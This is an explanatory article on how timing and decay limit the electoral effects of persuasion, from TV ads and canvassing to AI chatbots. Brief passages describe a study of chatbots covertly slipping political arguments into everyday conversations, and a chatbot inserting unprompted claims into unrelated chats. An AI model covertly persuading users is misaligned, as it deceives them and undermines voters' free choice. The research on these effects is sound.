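# How timing and decay shape the electoral threat from persuasive AI

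## What it means to persuade a voter, and how it is measured

Electoral persuasion is the attempt to change how people vote through messages such as television advertisements, letters, doorstep visits from volunteers and, in the last few years, conversations with AI chatbots. Political scientists have studied it since the 1940s. Chatbots have renewed interest in it because, in some experiments, talking to one for a few minutes shifts people's opinions far more than a campaign advertisement usually does.

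Whether a shift in voters' preferences affects an election depends on when it happens and how long it lasts. Suppose a message moves 5 voters in 100 towards a candidate in June, but all five drift back by November. A researcher who interviewed the voters in June would have reported a clear success, even though the message changed no votes. A much weaker message that moved 1 voter in 100 on the evening before the election would have changed one vote.

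### The persuasion effect

Nobody can observe what a voter would have thought without a message, so researchers compare groups. They divide people at random, give the message to one group and withhold it from the other, and ask both the same question afterwards. The persuasion effect is the difference between the two sets of answers. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), for example, it is the gap in average opinion between people whom a chatbot tried to persuade and people who had no such conversation. If 52 of 100 people in the first group support a candidate and 47 of 100 in the second, the effect is 5 percentage points. (It is also a rise of nearly 11 per cent, which is why researchers are careful to say "points".)

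Researchers have to decide at random which voters receive a message, because campaigns choose whom they contact, and people who watch a candidate's videos to the end probably already liked the candidate. Simply comparing people who received the message with people who didn't would mix its effect with differences that already existed. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, even in ways nobody recorded. It also answers an old objection to studies that find campaigns achieve little, which is that rival campaigns cancel each other out. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, an analysis of 49 experiments, Kalla and Broockman (2017) point out that an opponent cannot aim a reply at only one group without knowing who is in it. Both groups hear the reply, so the difference between them still isolates the effect of the message.

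Small groups differ by chance, however. With 500 people in each group and support near one half, a measured effect of 5 points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1 to 11 points. This interval is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, calculated by a method that includes the true value 95 times in 100. It contains zero, so the message may have had no effect. With 5,000 people in each group, the interval narrows to about 3 to 7 points, and the effect is "statistically significant", meaning that the interval excludes zero. Narrowing it to one point either side of the measured effect takes about 19,000 people per group, or fewer if researchers also record everyone's opinion beforehand.

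In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 American presidential race in 59 experiments, with samples of 1,000 or 2,000 people at a time. Their estimates varied from week to week because of noise. If journals had published only the significant estimates, readers would have seen one large success and several advertisements that apparently backfired, and theorists would have tried to explain a pattern produced by noise.

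Researchers measure opinions on many different scales, so they often convert effects into standard deviations to compare them. The standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average. For a yes/no question on which a share *p* says yes, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), or 50 percentage points when people split evenly. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) uses the 50-point figure to convert 1.5 points into 0.03 standard deviations (1.5 / 50). In a close two-way race, a tenth of a standard deviation is about 5 points. If 90 per cent of people are on one side, the standard deviation falls to 30 points, and the same 1.5 points becomes 0.05 standard deviations.

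### A shift on a scale and a changed vote

In many experiments on AI persuasion, people rate their support for something from 0 to 100. Suppose that anyone above 50 would vote yes, and that four of ten voters start at 20, one at 48 and five at 80. If a conversation raises each voter's rating by 5, the average shift is 5 but only one vote changes, that of the person who goes from 48 to 53. The same average shift would have changed no votes if that person had started at 40, and all ten if everyone had started at 48.

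In 2016 experiments by Coppock and colleagues, the average advertisement moved a candidate's favourability by 0.049 on a scale from 1 to 5, a small but statistically significant effect. It moved vote intention by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The researchers had expected favourability to shift more easily, since a voter can like a candidate slightly more without changing their vote.

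Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, report support for universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everybody, both as a scale score and as a vote share. They measured support on a five-point scale, then treated one of their questions as a ballot proposal, counting supporters as yes votes and neutral people as no votes. A shift of 0.49 on the scale went with a 21-point change in the vote, and a shift of 0.05 went with a 1-point change (confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). The larger shift was about ten times the smaller on the scale and about twenty times in votes, but the smaller estimate is too uncertain to make the second ratio reliable.

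Expressing support in a survey is not the same as voting. In a general election, most voters can decide how to vote from the party label on the ballot, known as a party cue, without further information. Someone can come to like one of the other side's policies, say so honestly in a survey, and still vote as before.

### Field experiments and survey experiments

In a survey experiment, recruited participants, usually paid, receive the message inside a survey and answer questions minutes later. In a field experiment, people see or hear the message in ordinary life, for example from a canvasser at the door or in an advertisement between other posts. Because ballots are secret, field researchers cannot look up how anyone voted. They can survey the same people days or weeks later, though non-response may bias the estimates, or they can randomise whole precincts, the small districts for which officials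 publish results, and compare vote shares. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) randomised precincts to test online advertisements.

Survey experiments are cheap, precise and good at ranking messages. They also guarantee attention, which no campaign can do. Hewitt and colleagues analyzed 146 such experiments, which American campaigns had commissioned to test 617 advertisements before airing them. The average advertisement moved vote choice by 0.8 to 2.3 points, depending on the type of race, when people answered immediately after seeing it. But the researchers expected much smaller effects when the same advertisements aired publicly.

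Velez and colleagues tested both designs in one study of 3,160 people who used a chatbot for everyday tasks. For some, the chatbot used stealth persuasion, adding arguments for one side to ordinary conversations over eight weeks without saying so. Others had a single conversation of overt persuasion, in which the AI openly argued for a side inside a survey. The overt conversation had about ten times the effect of the stealth persuasion.

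### Being assigned a message and receiving it

Part of that gap comes from people who never encountered the arguments. Most field experiments have this problem, since some people throw letters away unread or don't answer the door. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect*, a guide from a network of researchers who run experiments on politics and government, gives a worked example. Researchers assign 100 people to a programme and 80 take it up. The average outcome is 50 in the assigned group and 10 in the comparison group, so the effect of being assigned is 40. If assignment did nothing to the 20 who didn't take it up, the other 80 must account for all of it, and the effect of receiving the programme is 40 / 0.8 = 50.

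Assignment to the stealth chatbot moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. It also raised by 51 percentage points the share of people who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its side. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an effect of roughly 0.07 standard deviations among the people the arguments reached. This assumes that assignment alone changes nobody's opinion, which can be false. With campaign mail, for example, a voter may take offence at a disliked party's logo on the envelope without opening it.

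The effect of receiving a message is the right measure of how good the message is, but an election outcome depends on the whole electorate, including people who never read it. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) build on the political scientist John Zaller's two-step account of persuasion, in which voters must receive a message before they can accept it. They argue that most research on AI persuasion has measured acceptance and assumed receipt.

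Economists sometimes use another figure, the persuasion rate, which can make the same campaign look far more powerful. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, define it as the percentage of people who change their behaviour among those who received the message and were not already doing what it asked. In their example, a mailing raises turnout by 1 point. Only 10 per cent of the group received it, and 80 per cent would have voted anyway, so the persuasion rate is 0.01 / (0.1 × 0.2), or 50 per cent. Both figures are correct, but only the 1 point measures the change in turnout across the electorate.

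### Persuasion, turnout and deception

That example concerns whether people vote rather than how they vote. A voter who switches between two candidates moves the margin by two votes, while a supporter who votes instead of staying at home, or an opponent's supporter who stays at home instead of voting, moves it by one. Turnout is also much easier to measure, because American election offices keep public records of who voted. In a 1998 experiment in New Haven that DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe, canvassing raised turnout from 44.8 to 47.2 per cent. Canvassers reached only 27 per cent of the households on their list, so the increase works out at about 9 points among the people they reached. Kalla and Broockman accept that campaigns can raise turnout, although their best estimate of campaign contact's effect on candidate choice in general elections is zero.

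AI also seems to affect opinions and actions separately. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots urge British adults to sign real petitions. Across 15 versions of the conversation, they found no correlation between how far a version moved opinions and how many signatures it produced (r = 0.05). Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already had. An experiment that records only opinions may therefore miss an AI's ability to get existing supporters to act. However, the study did not test turnout, and signing an online petition moments after a chat is much easier than voting.

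Deception can change how people vote or keep them from voting. A false story about a candidate may change someone's choice, and an experiment would record that as a persuasion effect, just as it would for a true story. Lies about voting procedure can keep people from voting without changing their preferences, for example by telling them that the vote is on Wednesday, that their polling station has closed or that they need a document they do not need. Party cues do not protect voters against these lies, and the false belief has to last only until the polls close. Evidence that voters' choices are hard to shift in the last weeks of a campaign therefore does not show that these lies would fail.

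### Who might use persuasive AI

Campaigns, parties and allied groups are the obvious users. They already buy advertisements and pay canvassers, and AI offers them another way to make the same case, usually under their own name. Their difficulty is getting voters to receive the message, the first of Zaller's steps. Chen and colleagues estimate that chatbots could cost less per persuaded voter than conventional methods but would be much harder for campaigns to scale up, since few people choose to talk with a campaign's chatbot.

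Covert operators, foreign or domestic, hide who is speaking. Chen and colleagues cite the fear that a hostile state could use language models to produce far more personalised political content than any troll farm could. Such an operator needs voters' attention as much as a campaign does and must also avoid exposure, but it has no reputation to lose by lying.

The companies that run chatbots already have an enormous audience. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and the claims were widely noticed. A company that wanted to sway an election would presumably be more subtle. Velez and colleagues used a stealth chatbot to test what subtle persuasion could achieve, but even this restrained version made users somewhat more likely to call the chatbot biased and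 less willing to recommend it.

### Four quantities

How many votes any of these actors could change with persuasive AI depends partly on the immediate effect, the surviving share and reach. The immediate effect is the persuasion effect right after the message or conversation. The surviving share is the fraction of that effect still present after a given time. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports an immediate effect of 12.9 points that had shrunk to 1.9 when researchers re-contacted the participants, a surviving share of about one-seventh. Some researchers instead give a half-life, the time it takes for half of the immediate effect to disappear. Reach is the share of voters who receive the message or have the conversation.

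The number of votes changed is the number of people reached, multiplied by the immediate effect and by the share of that effect that lasts until the vote. Suppose that in an electorate of one million, 5 per cent have a persuasive conversation with an AI, the immediate effect is 10 points, and 40 per cent of it lasts. The 50,000 conversations then change 5,000 minds at first and 2,000 votes in the end. If all 2,000 came from the rival candidate, the margin moves by 4,000 votes, or 0.4 points. If the AI reached only half a per cent of the electorate, the margin would move by 400 votes.

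The fourth quantity is who is still undecided. The average effect should not be multiplied by the undecided share, because it already includes the people in the experiment whom nothing would have moved. But the average can mislead when the people in the experiment differ from the voters in question. A sample asked about basic income in a quiet month contains many people with no settled view. The electorate in the last week of a presidential race contains far fewer, and some voters will already have cast their ballots. Kalla and Broockman counted the days to election day itself and left early voting out because they could not get consistent dates for it. A "late decider" is a voter who settles on a choice in the last days or weeks before voting, so a survey that sets the cutoff at one week will count a different, smaller group than one that sets it at a month.

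## How quickly campaign persuasion fades

Most studies of persuasion stop after one interview, so researchers know much more about immediate effects than about how much of those effects lasts. Television advertising is a partial exception because ads start and stop on known dates, and researchers can track how opinion rises and falls around those dates by polling voters daily.

### Two million dollars of advertising in Texas

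In January 2006, Texas governor Rick Perry was running for re-election and faced a March primary for his party's nomination. His campaign let four political scientists randomly decide when its advertisements would start in different parts of the state and how heavily they would run. The advertising cost about $2 million. In *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011) describe the study as the first large-scale experiment involving paid political advertising.

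J-PAL's *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, a summary from a research network that runs randomised trials, describes an experiment during a campaign that advertised for three weeks in 20 media markets, the regions that American television stations serve. In 18 of them, the researchers grouped markets with similar populations and randomly assigned the starting date and volume of television advertising. A polling team telephoned about 1,000 registered voters a day and asked whom they would vote for, without mentioning the advertisements. The researchers could then compare markets that, on a given day, had heavy advertising, light advertising or none yet. The pollsters ran a shorter follow-up about a month after the television campaign ended.

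Advertisers measure television ad volume in gross rating points, which are the percentage of target households that see an ad at least once multiplied by the average number of times those households see it. An ad that reaches half the households four times each has 200 points. A hundred points means an average of one viewing per household and 1,000 points means ten, though some households see the ad far more often and others never do.

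Each 1,000 rating points of television ads aired in the current week raised Perry's vote share by 4.73 percentage points, according to the paper's central estimate, quoted in Washington Monthly. A week later, the effect of the same ads was −0.17 points, effectively zero. The heaviest volume in the experiment improved his standing by about 6 points. Radio ads had no significant effect, and the television effect was gone by the March primary.

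J-PAL works out what this means for a campaign's budget. The heaviest volume cost about $3 million a week, and 5 points in an electorate of 14 million is 700,000 people, so each convert cost less than $5. That is a bargain only if the converts vote within a few days. Perry's campaign aired the ads in January, and on these estimates it had almost no converts left when people voted. (Whether the same ads would have worked as well in the last week before an election is a separate question, which the January experiment could not answer.)

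Eighteen markets is a small sample, and weekly averages cannot show whether the effect took two days or six to disappear. The main ad also made little argument. It showed Texan landscapes, schools and doctors' offices while Perry spoke of his pride in the state, ending "I'm proud of Texas. How 'bout you?" An ad like that may create a warm feeling without giving viewers much to remember.

### Four curves for the same decay

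Hill, Lo and colleagues (2013), in *How Quickly We Forget*, tried to measure how quickly persuasion decays day by day. They had no experiment, so they combined records of the television ads in the 75 largest American media markets with a telephone survey of roughly 12,000 people, interviewed between 1 September and election day in 2000, when George W. Bush ran against Al Gore. For each person, they counted the ads each side had aired in that person's market on the day of the interview and on each of the 42 days before it.

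Because campaigns choose where to advertise, the comparison depends on statistical controls for factors such as party attachment, past voting in the county and late canvassing. That makes it weaker evidence than the Texas experiment. Campaigns advertise less at weekends, which helps the model separate the effects of today's ads from those of last week's. The researchers also checked the 7 per cent of respondents who watched no television news, whom ads should have influenced little. The estimated effect on them was small, but so uncertain that it could have been as large as the effect on other respondents.

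Hill and colleagues first compared ads by when they aired. Ads aired on the day of the interview had 38 times the effect, per viewing, of ads aired over the previous six weeks. They then fitted curves, mostly borrowed from psychologists' work on how people forget words and facts. Each curve has a starting impact and a decay rate *d*, and gives the share of that impact left after *t* days. The table shows the curves, the decay rates estimated for the 2000 race, and the resulting half-lives and percentages.

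| Curve | Surviving share after *t* days | Half-life | Left after 7 days | Left after 42 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | e^(−0.071*t*) | about 10 days | 61% | 5% |
| Logarithmic | 1 − 0.26 ln(1 + *t*) | about 6 days | 45% | 1% |
| Power | (1 + *t*)^(−0.616) | about 2 days | 28% | 10% |
| Weibull | e^(−0.494√*t*) | about 2 days | 27% | 4% |

With *d* rounded to 0.62, the share of the effect left on the power curve is 3^(−0.62), or 0.51, after two days and 43^(−0.62), or 0.10, after 42 days. The effect halves in the first two days, but it takes until the ninth day to fall to a quarter and until about the end of the fourth week to fall to an eighth. The exponential curve loses the same proportion every day, so each halving takes ten days. A half-life therefore describes all of an exponential decay but only the beginning of a power curve. Applying a two-day half-life to the whole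 month would predict that almost nothing remains, whereas the power curve gives 12 per cent.

Hill and colleagues prefer the power and Weibull curves, partly because the simple split had already suggested a steep fall followed by a long, flat tail. They report half-lives of 2 to 11 days, depending on the curve, and a summary figure of about four days for the presidential race. But the paper's coefficients imply a half-life of about two days for both of the best-fitting curves, so the evidence doesn't support an estimate more exact than "a few days."

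The data also give only weak grounds for choosing between the curves. The survey answers are less than four times as probable under the Weibull curve, which fits best, as under the exponential, which fits worst. The Weibull exponent of 0.616 has a standard error of 0.29, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 1.2. At the low end of that interval, more than 80% of an ad's effect would survive for six weeks, and at the high end about 1% would. The data are fairly strong evidence that today's ads count for much more than last week's, but any estimate of how much of the effect lasts for weeks is close to a guess.

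### Races further down the ballot

The researchers repeated the analysis for the 2006 races for governor, Senate and House, using an internet survey of 3,002 people in nine Midwestern media markets. An exponential curve with a rate of 0.742 fitted best, which leaves just under half of the effect after one day and about 2 per cent after five. They estimated half-lives of one to two days for these races and found no discernible long-term effect.

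The immediate effect, however, was about five times as large in the 2006 races as in the 2000 presidential race. Hill and colleagues estimate that if one candidate's ads averaged two viewings per household per day and the rival's averaged one, a day of this advantage was worth about 2.5 points that day in 2006 and about half a point in 2000. Six weeks of this advantage would have left nearly the same effect on election day, 2.6 points in 2006 and 2.9 points in 2000. The presidential candidate would have built it up slowly, while the candidate for governor or Congress would have gained almost all of it in the last few days.

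Few of the 2006 candidates advertised heavily in the early weeks, which makes a lasting effect hard to detect, and Hill and colleagues say they cannot rule one out. For a volume of advertising similar to that in the Texas experiment, their 2006 model predicts an effect of 8 points, with a standard error of 2.4, while the experiment found nearly 5. The two figures are compatible, though the model's higher estimate is what one would expect if candidates tended to advertise where they were already gaining.

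Two contests in the paper illustrate how this decay could affect elections. The model estimates that Deborah Pryce, a Republican congresswoman in Ohio, gained 2.2 points from her advertising advantage in the last week of the campaign, and she won by less than one. In the 2010 race for governor of California, Meg Whitman outspent Jerry Brown by $140 million to $25 million, mostly on summer advertising. She led until mid-September but lost. Her defeat could have had many causes, so it is only an illustration. Hill and colleagues conclude that votes in such races "can be rented" but "not bought".

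### From a survey answer to a ballot

Survey answers do not always turn into votes, and an opinion that lasts two days might never affect a vote. Hill and colleagues tested for effects on votes using the official results from about 3,000 counties in the 2000 presidential election. Ads aired on the day before the election had about 28 times the effect on the vote, per viewing, of ads aired in the previous six weeks. A candidate with two viewings of last-day ads to the rival's one gained about a third of a point.

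The ratio of 28 is rough because its denominator, the estimate for the earlier weeks, is only 0.03, with a standard error of 0.01. Moving that estimate within its margin of error would put the ratio anywhere from below 20 to above 80. The campaigns were also doing everything else they could on the last day, and the county analysis had fewer controls than the survey analysis. Still, the vote shows the same pattern as the survey, which is hard to explain if short-lived opinions never affected votes.

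### Why opinions fall back

Psychologists distinguish two ways people form opinions. Some people adjust their view of a candidate whenever they learn something, and can keep that opinion after forgetting the details. Researchers call this on-line processing. Others construct an opinion when somebody asks for one, from whatever comes to mind, so their opinion reflects an ad only for as long as they can easily recall it.

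Hill and colleagues argue that most voters who can still be persuaded in the last weeks of a campaign rely on memory, because people who follow politics closely and keep a running judgement have usually chosen a side by then. A few voters are still updating a running judgement, and they account for the small part of the effect that lasts. Gerber and colleagues interpret the Texas result similarly, as priming, in which a message makes some thoughts easier to bring to mind for a while.

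Laboratory evidence on how long persuasion lasts is mixed. In a 1995 study that Hill and colleagues discuss, participants read a list of fictitious candidates' positions and rated the candidates later. Their ratings reflected all the positions they had read, including those they could no longer recall, as one would expect of people who keep a running judgement. But they read everything in one sitting. In a study by Mitchell that spread the positions over several weeks, which is closer to how people experience a real campaign, each week's new position dominated the ratings. In a third experiment, most of the effect of strong arguments had faded after 21 days, except among the small group who most enjoy thinking hard.

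The theory also explains the odd fact that the largest effects in the 2000 data faded fastest. Voters with a high-school education moved the most and lost the effect the fastest, college-educated voters moved less and kept it longer, and those with more education hardly moved. If the big changes come from people who judge by what is freshest in memory, those changes should also fade fastest. Hill and colleagues infer this from the shape of the decay, however, and they say that it needs confirming in the field.

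One field experiment does not fit neatly with the theory that opinion change lasts as long as the memory of the message. In *"Outside Lobbying" over the Airwaves* (2021), Kalla and Broockman randomly assigned 31,404 voters to three weeks of interest-group television ads about either immigration or discrimination against transgender people. They surveyed the voters while the ads were on air, one day after the ads stopped or three days after, without revealing that the surveys were connected to the ads. Three of the four ads had minimal influence on opinion, and the effect of the fourth decayed within one day. Yet voters recalled the ads and remembered a fact from one of them. Evidently people can remember an ad without drawing on it when they give an opinion.

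An effect may also shrink for reasons other than forgetting. Participants in an experiment may give the answers they think the researcher wants, then no longer feel that pressure a week later, in which case the ads persuaded them less than it first appeared. That is unlikely in Texas, where the pollsters never mentioned the ads. The other side may also reply, as campaigns usually do, and a voter who hears the reply may return to their original view even if they remember both arguments perfectly.

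### New facts and new emphasis

Some types of message also fade faster than others. Coppock (2017), in *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects*, treats an opinion as a weighted sum of considerations. In his made-up example, someone's view of a policy is 0.5 times consideration A plus 0.2 times consideration B. A message that merely stresses A (a "frame") might raise A's weight to 0.8. A message that supplies new information leaves the existing weights unchanged and adds a consideration C with a weight of 0.3. The immediate effects can be equal, but Coppock expects the weights to drift back towards normal sooner than people discard something they have learned. After some days in the example, A's weight falls to 0.6, leaving a third of the framing effect, while C's weight falls to 0.2, leaving two-thirds of the information effect.

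Coppock re-interviewed participants in 18 survey experiments about ten days later and found that, on average, about half of the immediate effect remained. The effects of information lasted longer than those of framing. The power curve for presidential ads would leave only 23 per cent after ten days. The share that survives in a contested election is probably lower than Coppock's average, because his participants had read the material with some care, often on subjects that no campaign was fighting over that week, and he had chosen to repeat several experiments with large immediate effects.

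His paper also shows how easily a reader can mistake imprecision for decay. In an earlier study, a frame raised support for a bill by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale, and ten days later the effect was 0.41, or 58 per cent of the original. Because half the participants had dropped out, the later estimate had a wide margin of error and was not statistically different from either zero or 0.71. Someone who compared it only with zero could report that the effect had disappeared.

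Other survey experiments have produced similar figures. Tappin and Hewitt, in *Estimating the persistence of party cue influence in a panel survey experiment*, told Americans where the parties stood on five policies. Three days later, the influence of that information on their opinions had fallen by about half. Jeong, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, showed participants news items about breaking up large technology companies. People who watched a video from MSNBC, a left-leaning channel, wanted to break up about 0.49 more companies, from a list of nine, than people who watched a cooking clip. A week later the difference was 0.23. By then the effect of a Fox News article had almost vanished, while that of an MSNBC article appeared to have grown from 0.17 to 0.24. The growth is probably noise, because an article is unlikely to become more persuasive a week after someone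 reads it. Only 38 per cent of participants in the article experiment returned for the second survey.

Treatments meant to make Americans dislike the other party less wear off about as quickly. *Why depolarization is hard* (Bownds, 2025) reproduces the summary of a meta-analysis by Holliday and colleagues that pooled 77 such treatments. The average treatment reduced hostility by 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, and the effect decayed within two weeks. *Campaign mailers can affect voter attitudes* (Doherty and Adler, 2014) found that the effects of campaign mail in the 2012 elections also faded rapidly.

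### Holding an effect in place

A fading effect can still matter if the message is repeated. Hill and colleagues estimate that in the 2000 presidential race, a steady two-to-one advertising advantage gained a candidate about 1.9 points from the latest week's ads and another 2.1 from the previous five weeks' ads. Each earlier ad had only a small remaining effect, but those ads ran for five times as long. For the 2006 races, the estimates were 4.9 points from the latest week and 0.03 from the previous five weeks combined.

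Hill and colleagues extend the argument beyond advertising to wartime propaganda and the ongoing ideological conflict between parties. Repeated messages may sustain an opinion for years, even though the effect of any single message would disappear within days. The opinion should then weaken if the messages stop.

This is a sensible reading of the decay curves, but few studies have tested it directly. Jeong and colleagues tested whether two doses of partisan news have more effect than one, but their results were inconclusive. They calculated that a proper test of the Fox News articles would need between 12,000 and 36,000 participants, depending on the design, even if the second dose worked as well as the first. Repetition also does not make a weak message effective. In Kalla and Broockman's study, voters received issue ads for three weeks, and three of the four ads still had very little effect.

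### Persuasion that lasted

The clearest exception comes from France, where the Socialist presidential candidate François Hollande sent about 80,000 volunteers to knock on five million doors in 2012. For *Will a Five-Minute Discussion Change Your Mind?*, Pons (2018), who helped run the canvass, randomly assigned whole precincts to receive visits or not and compared the official results. The sample covered 4,674 precincts and about 5 million voters, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Personal Conversations on Voter Behavior in France*. The visits did not change turnout, but they raised Hollande's vote share in the first round and accounted for a quarter of his winning margin in the second.

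AEA's *Winning votes, one conversation at a time* (2018), an interview with Pons for the American Economic Association, puts Hollande's gain from canvassing at about 3 points. His margin over Nicolas Sarkozy was only slightly larger, so the 3 points must describe the effect where canvassers made contact, and the national effect was much smaller. The effect lasted unusually long. Almost all of it remained a month later, in the parliamentary elections, and about half remained two years later, in the European Parliament elections. Quartz's *Can you change someone's politics by talking to them for five minutes?* reports that the canvass began 11 weeks before the first round, so some of the effect had probably already lasted for weeks when it was first measured.

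The conversations lasted only three to five minutes, and Pons had not expected the effect to persist. He suspects it did because the French were not used to canvassers, so a party that could organise such an effort and wanted to hear what voters thought looked competent and interested. If he is right, the effect would shrink as voters got used to the visits. In the United States, he says, people who open the door often just tell the volunteer they will vote, hoping to end the conversation.

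In the other well-known case, *Durably reducing transphobia*, Broockman and Kalla (2016) recruited registered voters in the Miami area for an apparently unrelated survey. Canvassers then talked with some of them about transgender people and with a comparison group about recycling. In the conversations about transgender people, canvassers first asked for the voter's view and showed a video with arguments on both sides. Then they asked the voter to describe a time when others had judged them for being different, and to consider whether transgender people might feel the same. The conversations took about ten minutes.

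Of the 501 people in the two groups who came to the door, 385 were still answering surveys three months later. Warmth towards transgender people had risen by about 10 points on a "feeling thermometer" scale, more than Americans' warmth towards gay men and lesbians rose between 1998 and 2012. In every later survey, the people who had talked about transgender people remained more accepting than the comparison group. The conversations had made no difference to support for a local law against discrimination at three days or three weeks, but a difference of 0.36 points on a scale from −3 to +3 appeared at six weeks, after the researchers began to define "transgender" in the question.

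At that point the researchers also showed everybody a television ad attacking such laws, and support fell in both groups. By three months the ad's effect had gone, but the people who had talked with a canvasser were still 0.30 points more supportive than the others. The sample was small, and the differences measured after the ad are statistically significant at the usual threshold only in a one-sided test, which assumes their direction in advance.

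In both France and Miami, a person turned up unannounced, spoke with one voter at a time and got that voter to talk. The Miami canvassers deliberately used techniques that make people think actively about a subject, which should produce a stored judgement according to the memory theory. Broockman and Kalla say they cannot be certain this is why the effect lasted. It is also unclear which part of a conversation matters. The AlphaGalileo press release *Does Listening Really Change Minds?* describes a later experiment in which nearly 1,500 Americans had ten-minute video conversations. The results suggest that personal stories mattered more than attentive listening.

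The effects of many conversations do fade. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) cites earlier research in which the effect of a single conversation between supporters of opposing parties was gone by a three-month follow-up. In its own experiment, a five-minute chat with a chatbot made Democrats warmer towards Republicans, but most of that gain had faded a week later. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of a chatbot's political arguments remained after a month.

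The French effect may also have lasted because people voted within weeks of the visit. Those it persuaded voted for Hollande, which may have made it easier for them to vote for the left again in June and in 2014. Pons's experiment cannot separate the lasting influence of the conversation from the influence of that first vote.

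## What campaign contact achieves close to election day

Kalla and Broockman concluded that campaign messages persuade fewer people in the last week than in the spring, at least in American general elections, where most contests are between a Democrat and a Republican. In their analysis of 49 field experiments, the average effect of late contact on candidate choice was close to zero, even when researchers measured it soon afterwards. So even if persuasion fades within days, a campaign may gain little by keeping its money until the last week.

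### Forty earlier studies

Kalla and Broockman tried to find every study of how campaign contact affects candidate choice in the United States. They started from a published list, circulated it on researchers' mailing lists and asked most of the authors what was missing. They accepted randomised trials and a few designs that come close to randomisation. The studies covered letters, phone calls, doorstep visits, leaflets, and television and online advertisements.

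Kalla and Broockman converted each result to percentage points of vote share, using the effect on people who received the message where they could. They excluded effects that researchers had found only in subgroups not named in advance. They then averaged the results, giving more weight to precise studies. Their appendix includes a study of two Pennsylvania legislative races in which canvassing appeared to lower candidates' vote share by 6 points among the voters assigned to it. Kalla and Broockman assumed that canvassers had reached a fifth of those voters, which makes the effect of a conversation −30 points, with a confidence interval from about −60 to 0. This estimate is so imprecise that it barely changes the average.

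For contact within two months of a general election, Kalla and Broockman's best guess is that campaigns persuade about 1 voter in 800, or 0.13 points. The most optimistic figure they think the studies could justify is about 1 in 175, or 0.57 points. Only two of these studies had statistically significant effects. In one, the candidates knocked on doors themselves, and in the other, a group had first surveyed voters to find the persuadable ones. Faulty survey answers don't explain the result, because experiments that randomised whole precincts and used official returns averaged −0.02 points. Unpublished studies probably don't either, because Kalla and Broockman heard of at least five more experiments that nobody had written up, and all had found no effect.

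The evidence was thin, however, for phone calls and visits, the kinds of contact that seemed most likely to work. Only eight late studies involved them, and the average effect was −2 points with a standard error of 1.7, which is compatible with anything from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 1.

### Nine studies with a union group

Kalla and Broockman therefore ran nine studies of their own in 2015 and 2016 with Working America, a group affiliated with the AFL-CIO, a federation of American trade unions. Its canvassers asked each voter which issue mattered most to them and which candidate they preferred, then explained the candidates' records on that issue. People expect a persuasive chatbot to do roughly the same, since it can also ask what someone cares about and adapt its case.

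In the randomised experiments, the researchers first recruited voters by post to an online survey with dozens of questions on many subjects. Canvassers then visited these voters, giving some the political pitch and others an unrelated message. Both scripts opened the same way, so the researchers could compare the people who answered the door in each group. The follow-up surveys appeared unrelated to the visits.

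In the experiments that measured opinion within two months of the 2016 election, the average effect was −0.005 standard deviations, or about −0.25 percentage points, with a confidence interval of roughly −2.2 to 1.7. Pooling all the late studies of personal contact, old and new, gives an average of 0.58 points, with an interval from −0.50 to 1.66. It is therefore fair to summarize the average effect as zero, but the data are also consistent with an effect of one voter in a hundred. A campaign that held 200,000 late conversations in a state would gain about 1,200 votes at the central estimate and 3,300 at the top of the interval.

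The canvassers were evidently skilled. Six weeks before the 2015 Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia, they raised support for their candidate by about 11 percentage points, measured a week later. In North Carolina in 2016, they raised turnout by nearly 2 points, 43 per cent more than earlier experiments would have predicted. But on average, the same organisation could not change how people voted in a general election.

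### The same contact, early and late

Kalla and Broockman used four studies to compare early contact with late contact, or early effects with those that remained later. The table gives the effects in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets. An estimate less than about twice its standard error is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Contact | Early contact, measured soon after | Early contact, measured later | Late contact, measured soon after |
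|---|---|---|---|
| Mail, state legislative races, 2012 | 3.0 (1.0) | −0.7 (2.1) | 1.6 (2.2) |
| Television, Texas governor, 2006 | 5.4 (1.7) | −0.2 (1.4) | 1.2 (1.8) |
| Canvassing, Ohio Senate, 2016 | 5.9 (2.4) | −0.2 (3.0) | −0.8 (2.1) |
| Canvassing, Washington state legislature, 2015 | 5.8 (2.4) | 1.9 (3.4) | not tested |

The early effects disappeared, as the decay curves would predict. But decay can't explain why late contact did so little, because the late effects had no more time to fade before they were measured than the early ones did. In the mail study, voters received letters in mid-August or mid-October, and researchers surveyed them about five days later. If forgetting were the only problem, the October letters should have moved opinion by about 3 points, as the August letters did. The immediate effect seems to have shrunk as the election approached. Multiplying an immediate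 effect measured in June by the share that survives decay would therefore overestimate what the same message could do in the last week of the campaign.

This evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The drop from early to late contact is statistically significant only in Ohio. The precision-weighted average of the three drops is about 3.7 points, with an interval from 0.7 to 6.6, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The appendix gives the late mail effect as 1.1 points rather than 1.6, which makes little difference. But all four studies had a significant early effect, and comparisons that start from a significant effect tend to overstate it, so some of the drop may be an unusually large early effect followed by an ordinary one.

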